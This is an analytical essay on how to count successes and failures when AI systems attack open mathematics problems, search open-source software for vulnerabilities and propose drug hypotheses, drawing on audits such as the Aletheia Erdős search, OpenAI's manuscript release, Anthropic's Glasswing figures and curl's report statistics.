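Each of the 50 problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems has a checking program written for it. These programs can be wrong, and in July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their checkers might have missed correct solutions. A checker can confirm that an object works, but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. A perfect system would then score only 60% to 90%, and one that solved five of the 50 would have solved between 11% and 17% of the solvable problems. FrontierMath Erdős largely avoids this limitation, because a model can earn credit by disproving a false conjecture.

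The collection does guard against exaggeration, because mathematicians rate each problem's importance before anyone solves it. The first problem AI solved was a 2019 conjecture that its authors had tried and failed to settle several times. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that one of them, Will Brian, had rated it "moderately interesting" and expected a solution to be publishable in a standard speciality journal.

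Epoch AI also sells access to the checking programs, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far. Buyers can test any number of candidate solutions in private, so unless they publish their failures, readers again can't tell how many attempts a success took.

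## Audits of large searches through open mathematical problems

Bloom chose 68 conjectures before the trial began. A developer can instead run a system on every problem in a catalogue and sort the answers afterwards. Most of the work then goes into the sorting, and the number of successes depends on how thoroughly people do it. Feng and colleagues published figures for each stage of their search through the Erdős problems, so readers can see at which stages candidates were eliminated.

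### From 700 problems to five new results

From December 2 to 9, 2025, the team ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 open problems. They sorted the output in four steps:

1. A verifier inside Aletheia, which reads proofs in ordinary mathematical language, passed answers to 212 of the problems.
2. Mathematicians went through the 212 quickly and picked out 27 for closer study. Most of them were not specialists in the relevant areas, so some of their judgements were rough.
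3. Specialists checked whether the 27 were correct and answered the question that Erdős had meant to ask.
4. The team searched the literature for earlier solutions and consulted outside experts.

The team could grade 200 of the 212 answers as right or wrong. The other 12 were ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended.

| Stage | Problems | Share of the row above | Share of all 700 |
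|---|---|---|---|
| Listed as open | 700 | | 100% |
| Answer passed Aletheia's verifier | 212 | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| People could grade the answer | 200 | 94.3% | 28.6% |
| Mathematically correct | 63 | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 20.6% | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 38.5% | 0.7% |

The success rate is therefore 9.0%, 1.9% or 0.7%, depending on what counts as a success. All three are well below the precision figures for the same search, which leave out the problems where Aletheia produced nothing for people to read.

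A stricter count would include only the two of the five new results that settle a whole problem, or 0.3% of the 700. The other three each answer one part of a multi-part problem.

The solutions are also simple. Problem 654 is whether, in any large set of n points with no four on a circle, some point must have almost n different distances to the others. Aletheia showed that the answer is no by putting half the points on one axis, at plus and minus powers of 2, and half on the other, at plus and minus powers of 3. Each point is equally far from both members of a plus-minus pair on the other axis, so it has fewer than 3n/4 different distances to the other points. Bloom's site also mentions a harder version, in which no three points may lie on a line, and Aletheia got that one wrong.

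Problem 652 follows directly from a published theorem. Aletheia quoted the theorem with the wrong exponents and cited a version that the team couldn't find, but the argument still worked once they corrected it. Feng and colleagues judged some of the five to be at the level of graduate student exercises.

### The 488 problems with no candidate

The team didn't have enough experts to read Aletheia's output on all 700 problems, so they relied on its verifier to filter it. That left them 212 answers to read, or about 42 per new result instead of as many as 140.

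The verifier's false rejection rate is unknown, because measuring it would require grading the answers it rejected. If it rejected a good answer to 1% of the other 488 problems, it rejected about five good answers and kept 13, a false rejection rate of 27%. If the share was 3%, it rejected more than half of the good answers.

Reading a sample of the rejected answers could leave many good ones undetected. If experts read 50 of the 488 at random and found nothing of value, there could still be as many as 26 good answers among the rest (at 95% confidence), twice as many as the verifier kept. It would take less work to show the verifier published solutions to solved problems (Bloom's site listed 483 such problems) and count how many it rejects. But a verifier might reject polished human proofs at a different rate than proofs written by a model.

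The verifier caught at most 78% of the wrong answers. It passed 137 answers that turned out to be wrong, and the 78% assumes that all 488 answers it rejected were wrong.

Aletheia missed some problems that AI could solve. By the time the study appeared, other AI systems had solved six more problems from the list, although one, Problem 281, turned out to have an earlier solution. Aletheia may never have found the right arguments, or its verifier may have rejected them.

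### Why the literature search took longest

The team spent longer checking whether the answers were new and whether they addressed the intended problem than checking whether they were correct. A reader can check a short proof from the text alone. Showing that it is new requires ruling out an earlier solution anywhere in the literature, perhaps in different notation or as a special case of a more general theorem. A search that finds no earlier solution doesn't prove that none exists.

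Some of the earlier solutions were in unlikely places. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, and the paper's authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. According to another paper, a counterexample to Problem 707 goes back to a remark that Marshall Hall published in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem.

The count of new results fell from nine to five as the team and outside experts found earlier solutions or problems with the questions. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty, and consider it highly plausible that people discovered the remaining solutions years ago but thought them too minor to publish.

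For eight of the 13 answers that addressed the intended problem, a solution had already been published. Aletheia identified the published solution in five of these cases. In the other three it gave its own proof, and people later found the published one. There was no sign of copying in the logs, but the model could have absorbed the ideas during training, a risk that Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

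OpenAI ran into the same difficulty two months before the Aletheia search, in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, a vice president at the company, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom replied that "open" on the site meant only that Bloom knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers, and OpenAI staff deleted or corrected their posts, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

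Later work by Sawhney and Sellke made clear that finding those papers was useful, but finding papers is a different skill from proving something new. When people on social media credited GPT-5.2 Pro with solving Problem 333, the DeepMind team could correct them quickly because Aletheia had already found the published solution.

### Success rates of about two percent

Few people who tried language models on Erdős problems kept records like these. In January 2026 Tao pointed out that failures mostly went unreported, and that a public log of attempts showed a success rate of only one or two percent. Feng and colleagues say they reported their failure figures prominently on Tao's advice. They add that people who argue that AI is speeding up science tend to list the cases where it was faster than a person, and leave out the hours that experts spend on wrong answers, subtle errors and searches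 for uncredited sources.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a formal prover, a system that writes proofs for a computer to check, on 353 statements and resolved nine (2.5%). With so few successes, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%, so it is hard to distinguish from Aletheia's 1.9%, even before allowing for differences between the two lists of problems.

With a formal prover, users would not have to read wrong proofs like Aletheia's 137 flawed answers, but they would still have to check the meaning and novelty of the correct ones. A formal prover also has fewer known theorems to build on, because mathematicians have translated only a tiny share of their research into Lean.

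### Ten results without a count of failures

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results, with Lean proofs, from an internal version of its Astra model. The company chose problems, three of them from Bloom's catalogue, whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade.

OpenAI's release didn't mention any failures, though, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't disclosed how many problems it had paid to attempt without solving. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success, but he gave no number. The success rate could therefore be 50%, if OpenAI tried 20 problems, or 1%, if it tried 1,000.

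A newer model then produced results much faster. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a statement of September 21, credits a model that began training on August 28 with resolving more than 100 long-standing problems. On October 6 the company published 722 manuscripts from that model, and this time it disclosed how many problems it had given the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that there were about 4,000, and that the manuscripts fall into 372 groups of results.

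### One release, several success rates

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, broke the 372 results down four days later. By their count, 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases, while 42% had a complete Lean proof. Dividing by 4,000 gives these rates:

| What counts as a success | Results | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any group of results | 372 | 9.3% |
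| A full solution or a special case | about 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Any result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |
| A full solution with a complete Lean proof | about 18 to 156 | 0.5% to 3.9% |

The last row is a range because the percentages don't show how far the full solutions and the Lean proofs overlap. Dividing the 722 manuscripts by 4,000, which gives 18%, would count many results more than once because there are almost two manuscripts per group.

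The groups don't correspond exactly to problems either. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists one group that covers two separate conjectures. Another group shows that five colours are not enough to colour the plane, which refutes one of the three conjectures about that problem on Bloom's list and leaves the other two open. This result could count as a full solution or as partial progress.

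The share of results with Lean proofs also depends on how much work OpenAI has put into formalization, and the company promised to add more proofs as it obtained them. A rise in that share from 42% to 80% would make the results more certain, but it would not mean the model had solved anything new.

Comparing the overall rate of 9.3% with the 9.0% of Erdős problems on which Aletheia gave a mathematically correct answer is misleading, because 50 of Aletheia's 63 correct answers missed the intended question. OpenAI's results had not been sorted this way. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements as a whole matched the original problems. For some results, this is easy to check. For example, the Lean statement of the release's best-known theorem, on the Riemann zeta function, is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

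OpenAI's count would probably shrink much less than Aletheia's under a similar audit. Specialists know the main results on famous problems, so a forgotten solution is less likely than for an obscure Erdős question. But Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, describe OpenAI's manuscripts as sometimes hard to understand and incompletely cited, and invite mathematicians and enthusiasts to help rewrite them.

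### Withdrawals and repairs

OpenAI warned at the outset that some of the results without Lean proofs could have issues. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues report that 14 other proofs had needed repairs by October 10, which they consider normal for research at this level.

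Removing the three manuscripts would lower the success rate only from 9.3% to 9.2%, even if each had been a separate result. The 17 known problems amount to 2.4% of the manuscripts, but that figure is a poor estimate of the true error rate because nobody could have read most of the 722 closely in four days.

The way the errors spread is more worrying than their number. The proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions (Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers) relies on two other new results from the same release, and four manuscripts cite the theorem on the zeta function. Relying on such a result is safe if it has a Lean proof, but an error in one that doesn't could invalidate several others. Counting the manuscripts as independent successes would then overstate the evidence.

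### What the successes cost

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000. The average excludes computing used on problems that yielded no result.

If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, 4,000 attempts took about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per result. At the same conversion rate, that is roughly $1,100 to $11,000 per result, and about 1.6 times as much per full solution. These estimates may be too low, since in the FrontierMath Erdős trial successful attempts stopped early while failed ones ran until the money ran out.

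OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Constantin notes. This makes it less likely that the company picked the best of many parallel attempts, but it doesn't rule out earlier failures on the same problem. The 9.3% is a pass@1 score if each problem got only one attempt, but the success rate per attempt could be about 1% if each got ten.

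Two results fall outside the standard procedure: the theorem on the zeta function, whose write-up a person edited for readability, and a result on a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Leech and colleagues infer from this that the zeta result needed far more than three hours. If so, the average is a poor guide to the time spent on the most impressive work in the release.

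### Who chose the 4,000 problems

A search with a success rate below 10% can still make an enormous contribution. Nobody would think less of a mathematician who had solved 234 major problems for failing to solve more than 3,700 others. The new theorem rules out zeros of the zeta function with a real part above 7/8. The function's zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and nobody had excluded a strip of any fixed width before. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote, as quoted in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

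Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples, and most of the rest are general proofs, so the results do not seem to be mainly easy counterexamples either. By comparison, counterexamples made up 56% of the resolutions that models proposed for Jenne and colleagues' random conjectures.

The rate is harder to interpret, because OpenAI decided which problems to try. Adding another 4,000 problems the model couldn't solve would have halved it without changing any of the proofs, and adding easy ones would have raised it. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI earlier announced a rate of 45%. The model may have faced a different mix of problems the second time, or the company may have counted differently, but readers can't tell which from the percentages alone.

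Leech and colleagues found that the release claimed proofs for 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. That is 18%, about twice the overall rate, and the share would be higher if OpenAI didn't try all 500. Because someone else drew up the list, this result suggests that OpenAI didn't reach 372 by including many trivial questions, provided that the ranking was fixed before the release. But an important problem isn't necessarily difficult, and a ranking by AI models is a weak substitute for choices that mathematicians make in advance.

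### What mathematicians ask developers to disclose

In September 2026 nine researchers, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, formed an advisory group on AI, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external board, but they decided to set up an independent group and take no payment, according to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

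AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) a week before the October release, drawing on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. The group first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. Constantin reports that it also wants companies that produce such results anyway to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each one.

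OpenAI only partly followed this advice. It gave an average computing cost instead of a figure for each result, and it published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for just ten results. It also declined to stop using internal models, arguing that testing them on mathematics helps it develop better tools for the field. Without access to the model, nobody outside the company can repeat the attempts and measure how reliably the model succeeds.

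The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, recommends that mathematicians include a section in each paper on the tools and computing resources they used, make an active effort to credit earlier work, and state when they can't trace an idea to its source. It also calls for results to continue to be published in peer-reviewed outlets, because press releases and blog posts often lack the information others need to evaluate the results. The same recommendations apply to mathematicians who work with companies.

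These measures would help with two of the difficulties in the Aletheia audit, the uncredited sources and the hidden costs. But the declaration contains no request for a count of failures, and a disclosure section in each paper couldn't supply one, because a failed attempt doesn't produce a paper. Only whoever ran the search can say which problems the system tried, who chose them, and how many attempts it made at each.

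## Records from vulnerability searches in real software

Anthropic publishes several kinds of numbers about its vulnerability search that OpenAI left out of its mathematics releases. Its Claude models, mainly Claude Mythos Preview, have scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The company counts every candidate the models produced, including the tens of thousands that nobody has checked.

### From candidates to patches

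The table gives Anthropic's totals from May and its latest totals, from November. The May column covers only Mythos Preview, while the November column includes other Claude models.

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
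| Reported to maintainers without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Most reports skipped the review, so the rows don't form a single sequence. Anthropic sends some findings straight to a project's maintainers, sometimes because the maintainers asked for unchecked ones. As of May, 71% of reports had gone out this way. The 97 patches are 6% of the 1,596 reports, but the totals don't show how many of the 1,726 valid findings led to a patch.

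In November, Anthropic lowered its totals for reported and acknowledged findings after discovering that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of its other findings.

### Which candidates the firms reviewed

By May the firms had reviewed 8% of the candidates. Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious, so the reviewed candidates were not a random sample. Claude had rated 27% of all its candidates high or critical, compared with about 90% of those reviewed.

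The 90.8% rate therefore mostly reflects the candidates that Claude rated most serious, and may not hold for the 16,817 that it rated medium or low. The search had found about 20,900 real bugs by May if 90.8% of all candidates were real, but about 14,000 if the rate was 50% for those rated medium or low.

Precision shows no sign of falling in later reviews. Between May and November the firms reviewed about 4,500 more candidates and judged 96% of them valid. But Anthropic still chose which candidates they reviewed. Reviewing a random sample of 200 of the remaining candidates would estimate their precision to within about seven percentage points, and would add about 3% to the number of reviews the firms have already done.

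### Valid findings and severe ones

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme to secure widely used software, reports that as of May, reviewers had agreed with only 62.4% of the high and critical severity ratings they checked. The company applied that share to all 6,202 findings rated high or critical and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

Using the 62.4% in this way is safer than applying the 90.8% to every candidate, because here the checked and unchecked findings have similar ratings. The projection would still be too high if the firms had checked the most convincing reports first.

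In November, Anthropic listed 1,868 findings that both Claude and a security firm had rated. Claude rated 1,430 of them high or critical, and the firms agreed on 96% of those, up from 62.4% in an earlier comparison. The rise doesn't show that Claude had become better at judging severity, because the newer list includes only findings that Anthropic had reported or planned to report. It leaves out findings that the firms had rejected, and probably many that they had downgraded.

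Maintainers judge the findings more harshly than the firms do. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' for the findings where Anthropic had published both. Claude rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic attributes the gap to project-specific rules that maintainers often apply and that Claude doesn't have when it rates a flaw.

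Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, also doubts Anthropic's precision figure, because the public list then contained 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. This is weak evidence because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when somebody else has already reported the flaw, or when editing a finding's details creates a new entry for it.

### Firefox and curl

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had some of the best results. In early 2026 it confirmed 22 vulnerabilities among 112 reports from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that Mozilla then found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing a later model, Mythos Preview.

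The earlier result has a precision of 20% if only confirmed vulnerabilities count, although many of the other 90 reports may have described ordinary bugs. The later result's precision can't be calculated, because Anthropic doesn't say how many candidates Mozilla's engineers had to read. The increase from 22 to 271 also can't be credited to the model alone, because the second search may have covered more code or used more computing power.

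The results were very different for curl, a program and library that transfers data over the internet. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how somebody with access to the model scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, curl's security team confirmed one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions and one was an ordinary bug. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing".

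Suppose every finding had a 90.8% chance of being valid, independently of the others. The chance that at most one of five would be valid is

0.092⁵ + 5 × 0.908 × 0.092⁴ ≈ 0.0003

or about 3 in 10,000. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though not quite as unlikely as this suggests. Anthropic had reported findings to 281 projects by May, at an average of between five and six each, and curl's result probably became famous because it was so poor. Among 281 projects with five findings each, there would be a 9% chance of at least one result this bad. The three false alarms were also all of the same kind, so they may not have been independent errors.

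Another possibility is that curl had few flaws left to find. Its developers had already scanned it with three other AI tools, which led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in under a year. But the gap is large. The 90.8% precision in the other projects means odds of about 10 to 1 that a finding is valid, while one in five in curl means odds of 1 to 4. If Claude filtered its candidates equally well in both cases, the odds before filtering must have been about 40 times lower in curl.

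Curl also still had many flaws. Its next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project, and Stenberg (2026) announced another 22 for the October release. They were evidently hard to find, though. According to *Daniel's week* of June 12, a security engineer working with OpenAI had just spent a week on the code and listed 22 issues, one of which curl was then treating as a confirmed vulnerability.

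A later scan suggests that much of the gap comes from what people mean by "confirmed". In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes a batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanning service sent to curl in November 2026. Curl accepted five as vulnerabilities, all low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last was completely wrong. Its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described.

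The precision of that batch is 11% if a hit has to be a vulnerability and 91% if it only has to be a real problem, which is close to the security firms' 90.8%. Since the firms also count real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, they might have accepted many of the 36. Curl had also recently raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have qualified as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

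Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received from all sources described ordinary bugs, and 15% to 16% described vulnerabilities. Claude's November reports were therefore much more likely than most to identify a real problem, but also more likely to exaggerate it. Stenberg considers the reports high-quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

The flaws were minor, which does seem to reflect the years of auditing. Claude itself rated 44 of the 45 low and one medium. With the same distribution of ratings as its candidates in May, about 12 would have been rated high or critical.

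However, the same service had already found a serious flaw in September. Stenberg calls it one of curl's worst in a long time. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. Curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. In a tally of confirmed vulnerabilities, this flaw counts the same as each of the five minor ones in November.

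### What reports cost the people who receive them

The curl project paid rewards for vulnerability reports until the end of January 2026. A bounty that rewards correct reports without penalizing wrong ones encourages guessing, like a test that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers. Suppose a report costs $1 to generate and earns $500 if the project accepts it. The sender then profits on average whenever the chance of acceptance is above 0.2%, even if each wrong report takes up an hour of the maintainers' time.

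Curl closed its bounty programme because of what Stenberg calls "AI slop", a flood of worthless reports written with language models. The slop has since disappeared. From March 2026 most reports were of high quality, and the share that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities returned to 15% to 16%, its level before the flood. Models were improving when the bounty ended, so it is unclear how much each change helped. In a poll that Stenberg describes as unscientific, developers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

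But the number of reports kept growing. By May, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times as many as in 2024, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. Precision was the same as before, but the maintainers had more to read. At 30 reports a month, curl would get about five vulnerabilities and 25 other reports, compared with about one vulnerability and six other reports a month in 2024 at the same precision.

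Stenberg also complains that AI-written reports are long regardless of how complex the problem is, and asks people to start with a short paragraph they wrote themselves. Stenberg thinks someone who can't write that paragraph doesn't yet understand the flaw well enough to report it.

In response, the curl project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. Since October 26, it has required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that more volunteers can help assess and fix them. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. Stenberg concedes that public reporting gives attackers slightly longer to exploit these flaws, so the overload also puts curl's users at greater risk.

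Even a correct report can create more work than it is worth. When curl confirms a vulnerability, it gives the flaw a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue that security teams monitor. Curl has about 30 billion installations, so each entry leads many organizations to check and update their software. According to Stenberg, AI models now find strange combinations of settings that technically misbehave but that hardly anyone would use.

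People also argue about these borderline cases. In December 2025, curl fixed a bug that it considered too unlikely to cause harm to merit a CVE. The reporter disagreed and appealed to MITRE, the organization that decides such disputes. MITRE contacted curl three times between February and June 2026 before ruling that the bug was not a vulnerability.

### When repair becomes the limit

Finding and checking flaws is of little use until somebody fixes them. In June, Schneier (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. He wrote, "There's something fishy about the data that I don't understand," and criticized Anthropic for refusing to release details.

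Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before details become public. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, which would make the count too low. Many also had more reports than they could handle, and some had asked the company to slow down, since a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

The first reason no longer explains much, because the 90 days for the 1,596 findings reported by May 22 had run out by August 20. Maintainers had patched 629 findings in total by November 2, so even if all of these were among the 1,596, about 60% of that group still had no recorded patch. Maintainers may have fixed some of the rest without announcing it and decided that others were not worth fixing.

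Between May 22 and November 2, Anthropic's totals grew by about 91 candidates, 27 reviews, 21 reports and three patches a day. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458 reported findings, even if no more arrived. The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%. These rates are approximate because Anthropic began including other models and removed duplicates during the period.

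Checking is also still a limit. The firms' backlog of unreviewed candidates grew from about 21,000 to 31,600. But by November they had confirmed about 4,100 more findings than they had sent to maintainers after review. Some of those were duplicates or already known, and Anthropic says it has held back many others because it lacks the capacity to report them. Faster checking would therefore mostly lengthen the queue for repairs.

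Repairs go faster when an organization fixes its own code. Mozilla handled its 271 vulnerabilities within one release. Businesses that used an Anthropic tool to scan and repair their own software patched over 2,100 in three weeks, compared with 97 patched in the open-source search by the same date. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to open-source fixes usually depending on volunteers and a longer disclosure process.

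Models can also write patches, but these often need work. Many of the November reports to curl included a patch. Stenberg found a few of these patches almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study the report and write the fix. Eleven of the problems were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about the batch.

### How much the searches miss

Recall is much harder to estimate than precision here, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in Firefox or curl. Results on planted flaws are a poor substitute. Stenberg thought the flaws that the organizers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge planted in curl were rather straightforward. Several were crude errors in code for made-up protocols.

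Flaws found later provide a partial check. The May report on curl stated that the scan had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, which are errors in how a program uses its memory. curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026) describes such a vulnerability, reported in August. It affected versions 7.44.0 to 8.21.0, which include the code the model scanned. A second flaw, described in curl's *CVE-2026-10536*, affected versions 7.88.0 to 8.20.0 and was very probably in the scanned code too. In both cases, the program used memory after releasing it.

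Curl's June release allows a rough estimate of the Mythos scan's recall. The release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, including the one the scan found. If the other 17 were all in the code when the scan ran, the scan missed them, and its recall was at most 1 in 18, or 6%. The true figure would be lower, since people went on to find more vulnerabilities. However, some of the 17 may have entered the code after the scan or been removed shortly before it. The comparison is also between a single scan and months of work by many people.

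Two independent searches of the same code allow an estimate of the total, by a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one search finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 12 are in both. The first search found 12 of the second's 30, so its recall is about 40%. If its 40 flaws are 40% of the total, there are about 100. In general,

total ≈ (flaws in search 1 × flaws in search 2) / flaws in both

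The method assumes that a flaw found in one search is no more likely to turn up in the other. Language models probably violate this assumption, because they learn from similar data and find the same easy flaws. The larger overlap makes the method underestimate the total and overestimate recall. Suppose that 50 of the 100 flaws are easy and both models almost never find the rest. If each search independently finds 40 of the easy ones, the two will share about 32. The formula then gives a total of 50 and a recall of 80% for each search, twice the real figure.

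Independent searches find some of the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 of Anthropic's published findings that maintainers had patched before the company reported them. In one case that VulnCheck describes, the security company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. Stenberg also sees very detailed duplicates among the reports to curl. But to estimate Claude's recall from the 18 patched findings, one would need to know how many flaws other people found in the same projects and how many of those Claude missed.

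Outsiders can't yet make that comparison, because they can't tell whether two searches found the same flaw until Anthropic reveals the details. Anthropic's public list had 7,349 entries in November, but an entry names the project and the type of flaw only after the maintainers' deadline for fixing it privately has passed. Before then, it shows a date and a code computed from the details of the finding. Once Anthropic has sent the report, the entry also shows the finding's status, severity ratings and discovery date. The code will let anyone verify later that Anthropic had the finding by a certain date and hasn't altered it. Anthropic also keeps entries for withdrawn findings on the list, which makes misses harder to hide.

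In "Approaching zero bugs?", Stenberg suggests looking at the age of newly found vulnerabilities. If tools had already found nearly all the old flaws, people would find only recently added ones, so the average age would fall. This measures how much all searches together have missed, so it can't be used to judge any one system. It could also be misleading for a while, because a better tool may at first uncover older flaws than its predecessors did. In curl's data, neither the average age of vulnerabilities nor the number of bug fixes had started to fall. Stenberg concludes that curl is not close to running out of bugs, but cautions that data from a single project are very weak evidence.

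## AI-generated scientific hypotheses tested by experiment

A program can often confirm a software flaw in seconds by running the code again. Testing a drug on living cells takes days, and testing it on patients takes years, so researchers test only a few of the hypotheses that an AI system proposes. Experts usually choose which ones, so a good result may reflect their judgement as much as the system's ability. The test may also just have been easy to pass.

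### From thousands of candidates to a handful of tests

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which copies of the Gemini model propose hypotheses, criticize them and rank them in a tournament. The team used it to look for drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (2025), Guan, Cui and colleagues used the same system to look for treatments for liver scarring. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system, also called Robin, from the research organization FutureHouse. It looked for drugs against dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness.

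| Search | How researchers chose what to test | Tested | Worked | Other picks tested for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs | Oncologists picked from the 30 top-ranked | 5 | 3 | None |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs without earlier laboratory evidence | Experts picked from a ranked list | 3 | 1 | None |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drug combinations | Co-Scientist proposed them | 7 | 2 to 6 | None |
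| Co-Scientist, liver scarring | Experts picked the three top-ranked targets | 3 | 2 | Two targets picked by a scientist (neither worked) |
| Robin, first round | The five top-ranked of 30 | 5 | 1 | None |
| Robin, second round | Ten from a new list | 10 | At least 1 | None |

The first search started from a list of 2,300 approved drugs. Three of the five that the oncologists chose slowed the growth of leukaemia cells, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 95% for the procedure's success rate. The oncologists also favoured drugs with promising laboratory evidence, so the researchers who produced that evidence deserve some of the credit. The second search excluded such drugs and had one success in three, but with so few tests the drop could easily be due to chance.

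The number of successful drug combinations depends on how success is defined. Gottweis and colleagues tested each combination on two leukaemia cell lines for synergy, meaning that the drugs did more together than their separate effects would predict. Six of the seven combinations were synergistic in at least one line (86%), but only two in both (29%).

Even the number of tests can be uncertain. Ghareeb and colleagues write in their preprint that they tested five candidates in Robin's first round, but *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports ten. The preprint lists drug concentrations for 20 treatments, which fits two rounds of ten better than rounds of five and ten. The two hits that the preprint highlights would be 13% of 15 treatments, or 10% of 20.

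Some searches discard far more hypotheses. *Hakken* (2026) describes a system that predicts missing links in a database of biomedical knowledge. Experts chose three of its almost 3,000 prioritized hypotheses and sent them to an outside laboratory. Even if all three succeeded, that would only put the success rate of such hand-picked hypotheses above 29%, and we would know almost nothing about the rest.

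### The enrichment factor

Researchers who screen chemicals for possible drugs have a standard way of comparing a hit rate with luck:

enrichment factor = hit rate among the selected compounds / hit rate in the whole pool

Picking at random gives an enrichment factor of 1 on average. In the HIV data that Basu and Chakraborty used, 3.5% of the compounds were active. Their classifier's top 50 picks had a hit rate of 96%, so the enrichment factor was about 27. Its top 2,056 picks had a hit rate of 40.8% and an enrichment factor of 11.6.

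A low hit rate can be just as impressive. Another of their data sets had only 27 active compounds among 14,841. If a method picked 100 of those compounds and five were active, its hit rate would be 5%, but its enrichment factor would also be about 27.

The enrichment factor has a ceiling because no hit rate can exceed 100%. That ceiling is 28.5 in the HIV data but only 2.2 in the data on drug side effects, where 46.2% of the compounds are positive. A perfect method would therefore look much worse on the side-effect data.

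Nobody can calculate an enrichment factor for the leukaemia drugs without knowing how many comparable drugs would have passed the same test. The table shows how much the factor depends on that number.

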